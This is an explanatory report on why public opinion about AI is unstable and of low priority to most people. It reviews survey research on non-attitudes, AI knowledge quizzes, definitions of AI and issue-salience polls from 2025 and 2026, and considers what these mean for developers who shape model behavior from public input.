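# Instability and low salience of public attitudes toward artificial intelligence

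## What a poll measures when people have thought little about the question

Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are ordinary people's judgments about how dangerous AI systems are, how far governments should regulate them, and how they should behave toward their users. Researchers learn about these attitudes mostly from surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew on a database of 189 surveys of the public. Instability and low salience affect how much readers can rely on the resulting percentages. Instability means that the same person may answer the same question differently on another day or when it is asked in another form. Low salience means that people seldom think about the issue and give it little weight against other issues.

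The instability and low salience of public attitudes now matter in practice because developers can base AI behavior (what a system does, refuses, says and prioritizes) partly on what the public reports wanting. Dreksler and colleagues include guiding developers on how to shape model behavior among the uses of opinion research. Public answers could influence a model in two ways. A developer can write rules in plain language and train the model to follow them, and could use a poll to decide what those rules should be, for instance whether the model should ever recommend a candidate in an election. Or the developer can show people pairs of replies, ask which they prefer, train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the AI system until its replies score well with the predictor. Each of those ratings is a small survey answer, often given quickly. A few developers have already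 run public input exercises.

Polls by default collect raw opinion, meaning what people answer without preparation, information or discussion. Informed opinion, meaning what people answer after receiving balanced information or taking part in a discussion, costs more to gather. A poll of raw opinion records the view people already held, if they had one. Otherwise, the interview helped produce the answer, and any rule a developer copies from it partly reflects the questionnaire.

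### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | A lasting tendency to judge something favorably or unfavorably | A nurse distrusts medical advice from chatbots this year and next, whoever asks her |
| Non-attitude | An answer to a survey question from someone who held no view on it beforehand | A man who has never heard of open-weight models (AI models that anyone can download) picks "ban them" because the interviewer is waiting |
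| Salience | How readily an issue comes to mind, and how much weight a person gives it against other issues | A voter favors AI regulation when a pollster raises it, but thinks only of rent when choosing a candidate |
| Wording effect | A change in answers that the text, format or answer options of a question cause | Support for a rule on AI companions drops once "not sure" appears among the options |
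| Framing effect | A change in answers that comes from stressing one aspect of an issue before the question | People who have just read about AI in cancer screening judge a safety rule more harshly than people who have just read about AI fraud |

A single answer does not show whether the respondent has an attitude on the question. The nurse and the man in the table tick the same kind of box. Survey researchers did not begin to suspect that non-attitudes were common until they had asked the same people the same questions several times.

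### Three explanations of unstable answers

Between 1956 and 1960, the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed the same national sample of Americans three times, roughly two years apart. A survey that returns to the same people is called a panel, and each round of interviews is a wave. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) reported that on a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse estimated that members of Congress would have taken the same side about 18 times in 20, but he inferred this from their voting records because he had no repeat interviews with them. Response instability, the term for what he found, is the share of repeated identical questions to which one person gives different answers.

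Converse largely ruled out real changes of mind as the explanation for changed answers, because first-wave answers predicted third-wave answers as well as second-wave answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, answers given four years apart should have matched less closely than answers given two years apart. Smith (1981) adds in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute, that the overall totals hardly moved, so real changes of mind in one direction would have had to offset those in the other almost exactly.

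Converse therefore proposed what he called a "black and white" model. On any given issue some people hold a fixed opinion, and everyone else answers at random. If a share *s* of the sample holds a fixed opinion and the rest flip a fair coin, the share who repeat their answer is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Thirteen in twenty is 0.65, which gives *s* = 0.30. On this arithmetic a question that seven in ten people answer by guessing still yields a repeat rate of 65%, and a perfectly respectable-looking percentage on each side. (Converse later allowed that the coin might be biased, which changes the numbers and leaves the logic alone.)

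The model fit almost perfectly on one item, the statement that the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Converse had chosen it for the test because it was abstract and little had happened in those years to change a real opinion. Kuklinski and Peyton (2007), in *Belief Systems and Political Decision Making*, estimate that about 20% of people had stable attitudes on it across all three waves. Other items fit less well, and Converse supposed that a small group really was changing sides on those. He also found that people who had brought up a controversy unprompted were much steadier on it, nearly as steady as people are in their party loyalty. He called such a group an issue public. His account predicts that instability will be concentrated among people with no interest in the particular issue, that better wording will not fix it, and that the answers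 of those who switch sides will have little connection with their other views.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalyzed Converse's data and concluded that nearly all the inconsistency came from vague questions. In the power-and-housing item, for example, it is unclear whether "housing" includes homes for veterans or whether "leave" rules out inspections. Someone with a settled, mildly favorable view could agree in one interview and disagree in the next, depending on which reading came to mind.

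A simplified version of this kind of correction shows why the two men could read the same figures so differently. Treat each answer as a true position plus an error that is independent from wave to wave. Call the share of the variation in answers that comes from true positions the reliability of the question. The observed correlation between two waves then equals the reliability times the correlation between the true positions. With three waves, and provided that the reliability stays the same and that change between the first two waves is unrelated to change between the last two, the reliability can be worked out as

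reliability = (*r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃) / *r*₁₃

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second waves, and so on. The two-year correlations in Converse's panel ran from about 0.3 to 0.5, and the four-year ones were typically as high. Put 0.4 in all three places and the reliability comes out at 0.4, with true positions that correlate perfectly over four years. The flatness that Converse took for coin-flipping is also what a noisy question would produce if everyone's attitude stood still.

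So the timing alone cannot settle the matter, and we have to look at the other predictions. If Achen is right, clearer questions should make people's answers more stable, and informed people's answers should be about as unstable as uninformed people's. Early evidence supported the second prediction. Smith reports that neither Achen nor Robert Erikson, who reanalyzed the panel in 1979, could find any link between consistency and education, political interest or knowledge, and Smith's own reanalysis found much the same. But these were measures of general interest in politics, and Converse's issue publics are specific to an issue. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people how important a particular issue was to them, those who rated it more important answered more consistently.

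If the people who switched sides were guessing, their answers should be unrelated to their other opinions. Smith measured the association between the power-and-housing item and other domestic questions on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match. The average was 0.45 in 1956 and 0.41 in 1958 among people who kept to one side, and 0.09 and 0.13 among switchers, which is not far from what guessing would produce. Across all the policy items, however, Erikson had found a figure of 0.60 for people who kept to one side and 0.29 for switchers, which is too high for pure chance. This comparison cannot fully separate guessers from people with real but middling positions, who would also switch more often and look less consistent. Still, the results make Converse's account most convincing for the remote, abstract item he picked and less convincing for the others.

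Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, thought that both sides shared a mistaken premise, namely that a person normally has one opinion on an issue or none. They complained that "measurement error" was little more than another name for variation that nobody had explained. Their own example of instability came from a 1980 panel in which Americans answered questions on relations with Russia and on government services in January and again in June. Between 45% and 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. (These figures do not compare directly with Converse's, since here people could also take a middle position or declare themselves unsure.)

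Zaller and Feldman proposed that people hold a store of considerations on an issue rather than a single opinion. A consideration is any reason or feeling that tilts a person's answer one way. They assumed that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues and answer a question by averaging over whichever ones are accessible at the time. They also assumed that accessibility depends partly on chance, with recently used thoughts more likely to come to mind. One of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher really held both convictions and answered from a different one each time, rather than guessing or being confused by the wording.

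In a 1987 study, researchers interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. Some respondents reported what they had been thinking just after they answered, and between 36% and 48% of them, depending on the issue, showed some sign of conflict. The share was roughly 75% among people whom interviewers made stop and think before answering. Among those who reported their thoughts afterward, people whose remarks all pointed one way gave the same answer in June 87% to 96% of the time. People whose remarks split evenly did so 50% to 59% of the time, though there were only a handful of them on each issue. The size of these gaps interests me less than it interested the researchers, because the remarks were hard to code.

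Coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of the cases they checked. More importantly, conflict within a single interview hardly predicted instability. The conflict appeared between interviews, so people like the teacher did not feel torn while they answered.

This account links instability to low salience. Suppose that four-fifths of the thoughts a parent could have about AI tutors favor them and one-fifth count against them. If she answers from whichever single thought comes to mind, two separate answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If she goes by the majority of three thoughts, the figure drops to about 19%. People who have thought a lot about an issue have more considerations at hand, so their answers should change less, even if their considerations are no more one-sided than anyone else's.

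Zaller and Feldman's account also predicts that a survey's questions can influence the answers people give, which neither rival account explains well. They cite a Cold War split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen groups received different versions of a survey. In one group, 37% were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The other group was first asked about letting American reporters into Russia, which most people favored, and 73% then agreed to admit communist reporters. If people were answering at random, the earlier question would not have affected their answers. Vague wording doesn't explain the difference either, because the question about communist reporters was equally vague for both groups.

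The newest evidence fits poorly with all three accounts. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, ran 59 surveys, most of which asked people the same two-option question twice in one questionnaire, with other questions in between. On average, 23% changed their answer. In the earliest panel with adequate records, from 1948, the figure was somewhere between 11% and 33%. Rewording four questions from the American National Election Studies to meet current standards did not clearly reduce instability, which counts against vague wording as the main cause. Placing the same prompt before both askings made no real difference either, though on Zaller and Feldman's account it should have reduced instability. In another experiment, Jenke and King told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, gave them no other information, and asked them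 to vote in four races. The best policy is to choose A every time, but 45% did not. They conclude that much of the instability is randomness in human beings themselves.

Most of these questions asked people to choose between options described by lists of attributes, and only minutes separated the two answers. The short gap keeps out news and changes of circumstance, which makes the design good for measuring pure noise. But it also leaves little time for the considerations people have in mind to change, compared with the month between the teacher's two answers.

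### Opinions on a law that did not exist

Repeated interviews show that people's answers change. Researchers have also asked about things on which nobody can have a prior view. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. Smith reports that 33% of the sample took a side on it. Schuman and Presser got opinions from 26% to 31% of a national sample on two real but extremely obscure bills.

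Many respondents guessed at a bill's meaning from the words in the question and then applied a general outlook they already had, so their answers were not the random coin-flips Converse described. One of the obscure bills was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents apparently took it for a measure against inflation and supported it because they opposed inflation. Their answers expressed a sincere attitude toward rising prices, even though they were non-attitudes toward the bill. Such answers could even be quite stable, since the same person may make the same wrong guess next year, and researchers using a panel survey would then mistake them for settled views of the bill.

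A person who has never heard of a proposed "AI Safety and Innovation Act" can still answer a poll question about it by drawing on the words "safety" and "innovation" and a general opinion of technology companies. Dreksler and colleagues observe that many surveys assume respondents are familiar with AI and do not measure whether they are. They also warn that AI is "not just one thing". One respondent may picture a chatbot and another a driverless car.

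Offering an explicit "don't know" option helps somewhat to identify people who have no attitude, and typically raises the share who give that answer by 20 to 25 percentage points. But Smith cautions against assuming that everyone who declines to choose has no attitude. In the 1956 and 1960 election surveys, between a third and two-fifths of those who took no side were ambivalent. A developer who excluded everyone who took no side would lose some of the people who had thought most about the question.

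### The parts of an answer

These findings fit into a simple model:

answer = lasting attitude + effect of the question + effect of the moment + random error

The lasting attitude is the part of an answer that a person would bring to any interview on the subject. The effect of the question includes its wording, order, answer options and any framing that comes first. The effect of the moment comes from that day's events, such as a news story or a bad experience with a chatbot that morning. The rest is random error, which differs from person to person and tends to cancel out in a large sample. A shared error pushes many people's answers the same way, so a larger sample does not remove it. The question is the obvious source of shared error, but the moment can also cause it when everybody has seen the same news.

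Converse claimed that many people have no lasting attitude, and that their answers are random error instead. Achen held that people do have lasting attitudes and that vague questions produce the error. Zaller and Feldman argued that a person's balance of considerations is what lasts, and that people answer from a sample of those considerations, which depends on the question and the moment. Jenke and King held that a good deal of random error would remain however well the question was written.

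A single poll uses one wording on one date and records one answer per person, so its result combines people's attitudes with the effects of wording and timing and with chance variation in their answers. Separating these requires a study that varies one thing, such as the wording, and holds the rest constant.

| Part of the answer | Design that isolates it | What the design leaves open |
|---|---|---|
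| Effect of the question | Split-ballot experiment: random groups see different versions at the same time | Which version comes closer to what people want |
| Effect of the moment | The same question put to fresh, comparable samples on many dates | Whether a shift will last, until later rounds come in |
| Random error | A panel with at least three waves, or the same question twice in one interview | Whether the error comes from the question or the person |
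| Lasting attitude | A panel that asks about one subject in several wordings, with the answers averaged | Whether people are judging the subject itself or a steady misreading of it |

The reliability formula above requires three waves because with only two, a low correlation could come from error or from real change, and the data can't be used to distinguish them. *Capturing Campaign Effects*, a book on election surveys, discusses two other problems with panels, attrition (people drop out) and conditioning (earlier interviews alter later answers). For example, someone who has been asked five questions about AI risk may start reading about it.

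Surveying a new sample each time avoids both problems, but the samples need to resemble one another. Researchers can be most confident of this with probability samples, which they draw at random from the population, and less confident with opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Of the AI surveys that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples. A monthly German survey of about a thousand people, which ran from 2020 to 2024, was unusually good for studying how answers depend on when people are asked.

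The model simplifies by adding the parts together as if a question affected everyone's answers equally. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues in which earlier questions shifted the answers of people with mixed feelings about an important issue by an average of 19 percentage points, but did not affect other people's answers. An average wording effect of five points across a whole sample may therefore consist of a large effect on a conflicted minority and none on the rest.

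## What people know about AI and what they take the word to mean

People can hold a lasting attitude toward AI only if the word means something to them and its meaning stays much the same between interviews. Pollsters have asked people how much they know about AI, tested them with factual questions, and asked what they had in mind when they answered. A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a graphic designer who uses image generators every day may rate her knowledge highly, have no idea how the tools work, and think only of image generators when a pollster mentions AI.

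### How much people say they know

In national US polls, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people in April 2025 and March 2026 how much they felt they knew about AI. The share who answered "a great deal" or "a good amount" was 47% in 2025 (12% and 35%) and 45% in 2026 (14% and 31%). The share who said they knew "hardly anything" went from 17% to 19%. Changes this small could easily be sampling noise, so the safest reading is that self-rated knowledge did not change.

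AI use grew a good deal between the same two polls. The share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who volunteered that they never use it fell from 33% to 27%. Quinnipiac changed some of the other activities on its list, which may have affected the second figure. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. Pew also changed its question, from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. The newer wording leaves out anyone who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so it probably doesn't exaggerate the growth.

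People may raise their standard for what counts as knowing about AI as the technology changes, so someone who learned to use a chatbot in 2025 might have read about newer systems in 2026 and felt no better informed. Alternatively, using a tool may teach people what it is good for but nothing they would call knowledge of AI. The polls can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Americans became more willing to judge AI between 2025 and 2026, although by their own account they learned little about it. Quinnipiac asked respondents whether the people leading AI development represent their interests, and offered not knowing enough to say as an answer. The share choosing that answer fell from 54% to 46%. The share with no answer on whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives fell from 18% to 11%. People may have had good reasons for their new judgments, such as a bad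 experience with a chatbot, but constant news coverage could also have produced this change by making "don't know" feel like an odd thing to say.

Self-ratings are only a rough guide to what people know about AI. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, gave a six-question quiz to 11,004 American adults in December 2022. Of the people who said they had heard "a lot" about AI, 47% answered all six questions correctly, compared with 29% of those who had heard "a little" and 4% of those who had heard nothing. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also report a mismatch between self-reported and tested knowledge.

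### What people get right on tests

Quiz results depend heavily on the questions, so the table below describes the main ones. They come from the 2022 quiz and two other surveys. Pew tested 5,101 adults in May 2023 for *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (Sidoti and Vogels, 2023). The polling firm YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April 2026 what "LLM" stands for and told them not to look it up. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system that chatbots run on.

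| Source | What respondents had to identify | Right answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | Which health product uses AI | A wearable fitness tracker (the wrong answers were a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter) | 68% |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Which email feature uses AI | Sorting messages as spam | 51% |
| Sidoti and Vogels | What a deepfake is | A realistic computer-made image, video or recording of something that never happened | 42% |
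| YouGov | What "LLM" stands for | Large language model | 34% |
| Sidoti and Vogels | How LLMs such as ChatGPT produce answers | From word patterns they learned from internet text | 32% |
| Sidoti and Vogels | Which of four passwords is the most secure | The strongest of the four | 87% |
| Sidoti and Vogels | What website cookies do | Track a user's visits and activity | 67% |
| Sidoti and Vogels | Whether a national US law governs how companies use the data they collect | No such law exists | 23% |
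| Sidoti and Vogels | At what ages children's data has special legal protection online | Under 13, unless a parent consents | 21% |

The 2022 questions were not hard. A person could pick the fitness tracker simply because it was the most computer-like object on the list. Pew Research Center's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life* reprinted the customer service question, whose wrong answers included a page of frequently asked questions and a feedback survey. Some people will also have guessed, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If everyone who did not know the answer had guessed, 51% correct on the spam question would mean that only about 35% knew. But Pew also offered "not sure", and people who chose it were not guessing, so the real figure lies somewhere between 35% and 51%.

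Men answered all six questions correctly more often than women (38% against 23%), but part of that gap may reflect men's greater willingness to guess. Women chose "not sure" more often on every item, and Kennedy and colleagues note that women did the same in earlier quizzes on science and politics.

Only the question on how ChatGPT produces its answers tests whether people understand the technology. In May 2023, 32% got it right, 15% got it wrong and 53% were not sure. Among college graduates, 49% were right, compared with 17% of people with a high school education or less. Far fewer people had used a chatbot three years ago, so the share who would answer correctly today may well be higher. The answer counted as right is also less accurate now, because many chatbots search the web before they reply, and a respondent who thinks that a chatbot looks things up is no longer simply wrong.

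YouGov's question is newer but tests vocabulary. Someone can know roughly how a chatbot works without recognizing the abbreviation, or can have picked it up from the news and know nothing else. Daily use seems to help surprisingly little, as 41% of people who use AI every day knew what the letters stood for, compared with 34% overall.

The most discouraging result comes from a true-or-false quiz that the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, wrote for 1,547 American adults. According to the article *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, only 16% reached the pass mark of 12 out of 20. Random guessing would produce a pass about 25% of the time, so many people must either have declined to answer or have held the same wrong beliefs. Shared wrong beliefs are the more troublesome possibility for anyone who reads polls, because they skew answers in the same direction.

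Pew's 2023 quiz suggests that the public knows less about AI than about passwords and cookies, which people deal with directly, and somewhat more than about privacy law. The exact rankings mean little, because the difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends on the wrong answers offered. Still, few people would dismiss parents' views on children's online privacy just because most parents cannot name the age in the statute. People were also more aware of the limits of their knowledge on AI. More than three in four of those who did not know how ChatGPT works said they were not sure, whereas on the children's privacy rule, nearly as many people chose a wrong answer (38%) as said they were not sure (40%).

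### What people picture

Two respondents who know facts about AI may still have different things in mind when they answer questions about it. Gottfried and colleagues asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%, images and videos at 7%, and generative AI and large language models at 6%. Fewer than one person in 200 named driverless cars. Another 4% gave a negative view of AI instead of a type, and 8% gave no answer.

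An earlier experiment shows how much the choice of term matters. In June 2018, before today's chatbots, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, showed 2,000 American adults a list of ten applications, all using AI or machine learning (software that learns from data). They asked each person which of the ten used one technology, chosen at random from "artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics". They left the terms undefined to see what people already took them to mean.

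In the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, most people who saw the term "artificial intelligence" ticked machines that talk or move: social robots (64%), virtual assistants such as Siri (63%), driverless cars (56%) and drones that fly without a human controller (54%). Most left out software that works in the background, such as Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging and the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. Changing the term altered the answers for all ten applications except social robots. People who saw "automation" ticked about one more application than people who saw "artificial intelligence", while "machine learning" made no detectable difference to the number ticked.

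Zhang and Dafoe suggest three reasons why people ticked so few boxes. The first is that some respondents were not paying attention. Even in the "robotics" group, only 68% ticked industrial robots, and people who finished the survey unusually quickly or slowly were more likely to skip items that plainly belonged. The second is that some had barely heard of the technology. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2017 survey in which only 9% of the British public had heard of machine learning, and a European Union survey from the same year in which fewer than half of residents recalled seeing, hearing or reading anything about AI in the previous twelve months. The third is the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling something AI once it becomes ordinary. If that is right, the meaning of the word keeps changing, and when a poll repeats the same question every year, respondents gradually come to answer it about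 different things.

These differences in meaning do not always change people's opinions. Zhang and Dafoe also asked people whether they agreed that the technology requires careful management, and randomly varied whether the statement mentioned AI, robots or both. About eight in ten agreed with each version. The statement is so general that what a person pictures hardly matters. It would matter more for a question about whether AI should be allowed to act without human approval, since one respondent may be thinking of software that picks songs and another of an armed drone.

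The company Second Raven tried to link people's answers about AI to what they picture in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an article that recommends the kind of AI-run interview the company used. On October 30, 2025, it asked 500 American adults, matched to census figures, whether they agreed with a statement from an Ipsos poll: "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking of.

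Most people had been thinking of tools like ChatGPT, while others had in mind voice assistants, search, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. The type of AI mattered less than whether people had considered its effects on individuals or on society. Among those who considered only individuals, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who gave at least some thought to society, for instance to jobs or privacy, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The groups contained roughly 320 and 180 people, so chance could shift the 31-point difference in agreement by about nine points either way, too little to explain it.

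The cause of the difference is less clear, because the interview came after the answer. A person who already disliked AI could easily have cited job losses to justify a "disagree", and a person who liked it could have mentioned the emails it helped her write. In both cases, the attitude would have produced the reason. Second Raven instead holds that people's answers followed from what they happened to be thinking about, which is close to Zaller and Feldman's account of considerations. Testing this would require prompting a random half of the sample to think about society before answering.

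Second Raven also claims to have explained why Ipsos found the country evenly split (42% to 41%) when Pew, in the same year, found 50% concerned and 10% excited. That claim goes too far, because the company never repeated Pew's question and its own result does not match the Ipsos poll very well, with only half as many people disagreeing. The interviews do make it plausible that a single percentage can combine two different judgments, one about a useful product and one about where society is heading.

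### Whether a definition helps

Pollsters can try to get everyone to answer about the same thing by defining AI, but their definitions differ. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, told 1,330 American adults that AI is "the ability of computers to learn and act like humans". Quinnipiac's question describes technology that lets computers do tasks that people typically do, such as creating text and making decisions. Someone who has just read that a machine acts like a human is likely to have a different idea of AI in mind than someone who has just read about data processing.

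The FrameWorks Institute, which researches how to communicate about social issues, tested definitions of AI in a pilot survey of 250 people. *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, its report on the work, came out in May 2026, but the fieldwork dates from 2022 to 2024. Respondents first defined AI in their own words. Some called it computation or something that humans build and program. Others described an imitation of human intelligence, or a sentient being that acts on its own. Respondents then rated nine statements, such as "AI can do everything that humans can", and answered some unrelated questions. Next, each person read one of five short definitions and rated the statements again. All five described AI as something that processes large amounts of data to find patterns or connections, and one added that AI lacks human-like awareness or consciousness.

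Only 21% said that their understanding had changed, but the ratings as a whole moved toward what FrameWorks counted as correct, and it concluded that seeing a definition is enough to improve understanding. The design cannot support that conclusion, because everyone read a definition and there was no comparison group to show how far ratings would have drifted just because people were answering a second time. People who have just read that AI lacks consciousness will also tend to repeat it a minute later, whether or not they believe it, and FrameWorks did not check what they thought a month later. It is also unclear whether every change was an improvement, since FrameWorks treated "AI can develop a consciousness" as a misconception, though philosophers still argue about it. A pollster who uses such a definition gives respondents an answer to a disputed question before asking for their views.

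### Do people who know more think differently?

In the 2022 Pew quiz, people who knew more about AI were somewhat less concerned about it. Among those who got all six questions right, 31% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 21% were more excited than concerned. Among those who got two or fewer right, the figures were 42% and 12%. If everyone in the country had shared the top scorers' views, overall concern would have been 31% instead of 38%, and it would still have outweighed excitement. Teaching people about AI would probably change their views less than this, because top scorers were also richer and better educated, and income and education may affect views by themselves.

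Practical experience divides people more. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 58% of people with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, compared with 31% of everyone else. The link remained after they adjusted for age, sex, income, education, party and other factors. Palm and colleagues review other studies with similar results. In Germany, people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. In another study, people with more knowledge and experience were more willing to accept driverless cars and AI surgery, but not autonomous weapons. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 American adults in May 2026, daily users differed from the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

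However, people who like AI are more likely to use and study it, so these comparisons cannot show that knowledge makes anyone more favorable toward it. Differences between age groups are evidence against this idea. In YouGov's poll, 60% of Generation Z knew what LLM stands for, compared with 18% of baby boomers, and young adults had also done best on Pew's question about how chatbots work. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm both society and themselves. Testing whether knowledge changes attitudes requires informing some people and not others, as Battiston and colleagues did in an experiment in three countries.

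There is little evidence that people who know more about AI hold firmer views of it. Top scorers on the Pew quiz were, if anything, slightly more likely to be equally concerned and excited (47%, against 43% of low scorers), and in Zaller and Feldman's interviews, people with mixed thoughts changed their answers most often. But people took the Pew quiz only once, so the results cannot show whether their opinions last. Smith's review found no link between general political knowledge and consistency.

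### Knowledge that bears on conduct

Much of what people might want from an AI system concerns honesty, privacy or tact, which they learn about in ordinary life. Patients who know no pharmacology can have sensible views on whether a doctor should soften bad news, because they know what it is like to receive it. Similarly, a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot should recommend a candidate in an election has no obvious need for respondents who can spell out an abbreviation.

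Some questions about how AI should behave do depend on a technical fact, though. Suppose a pollster asks whether a chatbot should answer medical questions without a warning. Someone who believes the chatbot copies its answers from a database that doctors have checked may well say yes, but might say no after learning that it composes its answers and can get them wrong.

People can often learn the important fact about AI, that it can be wrong, without learning how it works. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 49% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time, and 27% said hardly ever. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant knows most of what she needs to decide whether to trust its medical answers, even if she could not say what a language model is.

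The Pew and YouGov quizzes do not measure this practical knowledge, such as whether a developer can make a model refuse a certain request every time, or whether a chatbot can detect that a user is a child. Facts like these determine whether a proposed rule would work. Anyone who wants to give informed people's answers more weight, as the epistocratic argument recommends, would need a test that covers such facts, and the people who passed it might not be the same people who know that spam filters use AI.

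## How much AI matters to people compared with other issues

How well people understand AI may not match how much they worry about it compared with issues such as rent. Pollsters measure how much an issue matters with open questions, lists and ratings. In 2026 these methods gave figures for AI ranging from under 1% to 91%, and much of that range comes from differences between the methods.

Suppose a bus driver worries most about grocery prices, then about her son's school, and then about AI replacing drivers. If a pollster asks her to name the country's most important problem, she names prices. If she can pick two issues from a list, she picks prices and education. If the pollster asks whether AI is important to her vote, she says yes. All three answers are honest, but if everyone answered as she did, AI would score 0% on the open question, 0% on the list and 100% on the rating.

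An open-ended question comes closest to measuring salience, because people have to think of the issue without help. When people pick from a list, they are reminded that the issue exists but still have to choose between issues. When they rate each issue separately, they don't have to choose, so a person who calls AI important can say the same of ten other issues.

### What people bring up without a prompt

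The polling company Gallup asks Americans every month what they consider the most important problem facing the country, and sorts their answers into categories. AI has no category of its own in this *Most Important Problem* series. The nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", was named by 1% of respondents in April, August, September and October 2026, and by less than 0.5% in the other months from January on. In October, 17% named the cost of living.

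The small rise since July means little, because in a sample of 1,000, an increase from four people naming technology to five moves the reported figure from "less than 0.5%" to 1%. The surge of concern about AI in September 2026 barely showed in this series, if at all.

Some worries about AI may be counted in other categories. Someone who answers "a machine is going to take my job" could be counted under jobs, which drew 1% in October. Even if all of those answers had been about AI, AI's total would have been only about 2%. Other AI answers could be in the catch-all category for other non-economic problems, which 4% of people fell into in the July results from Gallup (2026). Counting all of those as AI too would be unreasonable, and would still leave AI well behind the cost of living. Gallup also let people give more than one answer. The July percentages add up to 133%, so respondents gave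 about 1.3 answers each, but hardly anyone mentioned AI.

However, the question asks about the country's main problem, so workers who fear for their own jobs have no particular reason to mention that fear. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. A personal worry can evidently be common and spread quickly even when almost nobody calls it the country's main problem.

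In July 2026, Pew asked 2,779 registered voters an open question about which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Economic issues came first at 29%, and about half of those answers concerned the cost of living. Government ethics and reform followed at 9%, immigration at 7%, healthcare at 5%, and foreign policy and Donald Trump at 4% each. Fewer than 4% named AI, so it did not appear on the published chart. The answers on the chart account for only 58% of voters, so AI was one of many subjects that few voters named. Some people who worry about AI may also have doubted that their local candidates would have anything useful to say about it.

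The polling firm Ipsos found the same gap between views and priorities. More than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats agreed that the government should regulate AI and that AI development should slow down. But when Ipsos asks people what is on their minds, AI and data centers do not come near the top, "at least not yet", Ipsos pollster Alec Tyson said in Techyes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026).

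### What people choose from a list

Few voters choose AI as a top issue even when a survey lists it as an option, which suggests that people aren't merely forgetting to mention it. In May 2026, Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts which of 23 issues Congress should make a top priority (*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026). AI was the first choice of 1% and the first or second choice of 2%, compared with 16% and 30% for inflation and the cost of living. In June, Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters which of 16 issues was the biggest facing the country. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of another 3%, while 46% ranked the cost of living first or second.

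Forgetfulness therefore explains little, because "artificial intelligence" was on Navigator's list and these voters picked something else. If they had chosen at random from the list, about 4% would have picked AI first, four times as many as did.

A list of issues also cannot measure concern about anything the pollster leaves off it. Navigator had not offered AI as an option in any of its four earlier rounds, which went back to February 2025. A voter who cared only about AI would have had to pick another issue or say "don't know", so the earlier rounds cannot show whether AI has become more important to people.

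The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought AI would likely cause human extinction, but only 6% chose AI from a list as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

These figures imply that voters who said AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely to make it a priority than other voters. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI as a priority, then about 2% did both, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. About 4% of all voters ranked AI as a priority but did not think extinction likely, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. Both results are rough because of rounding.

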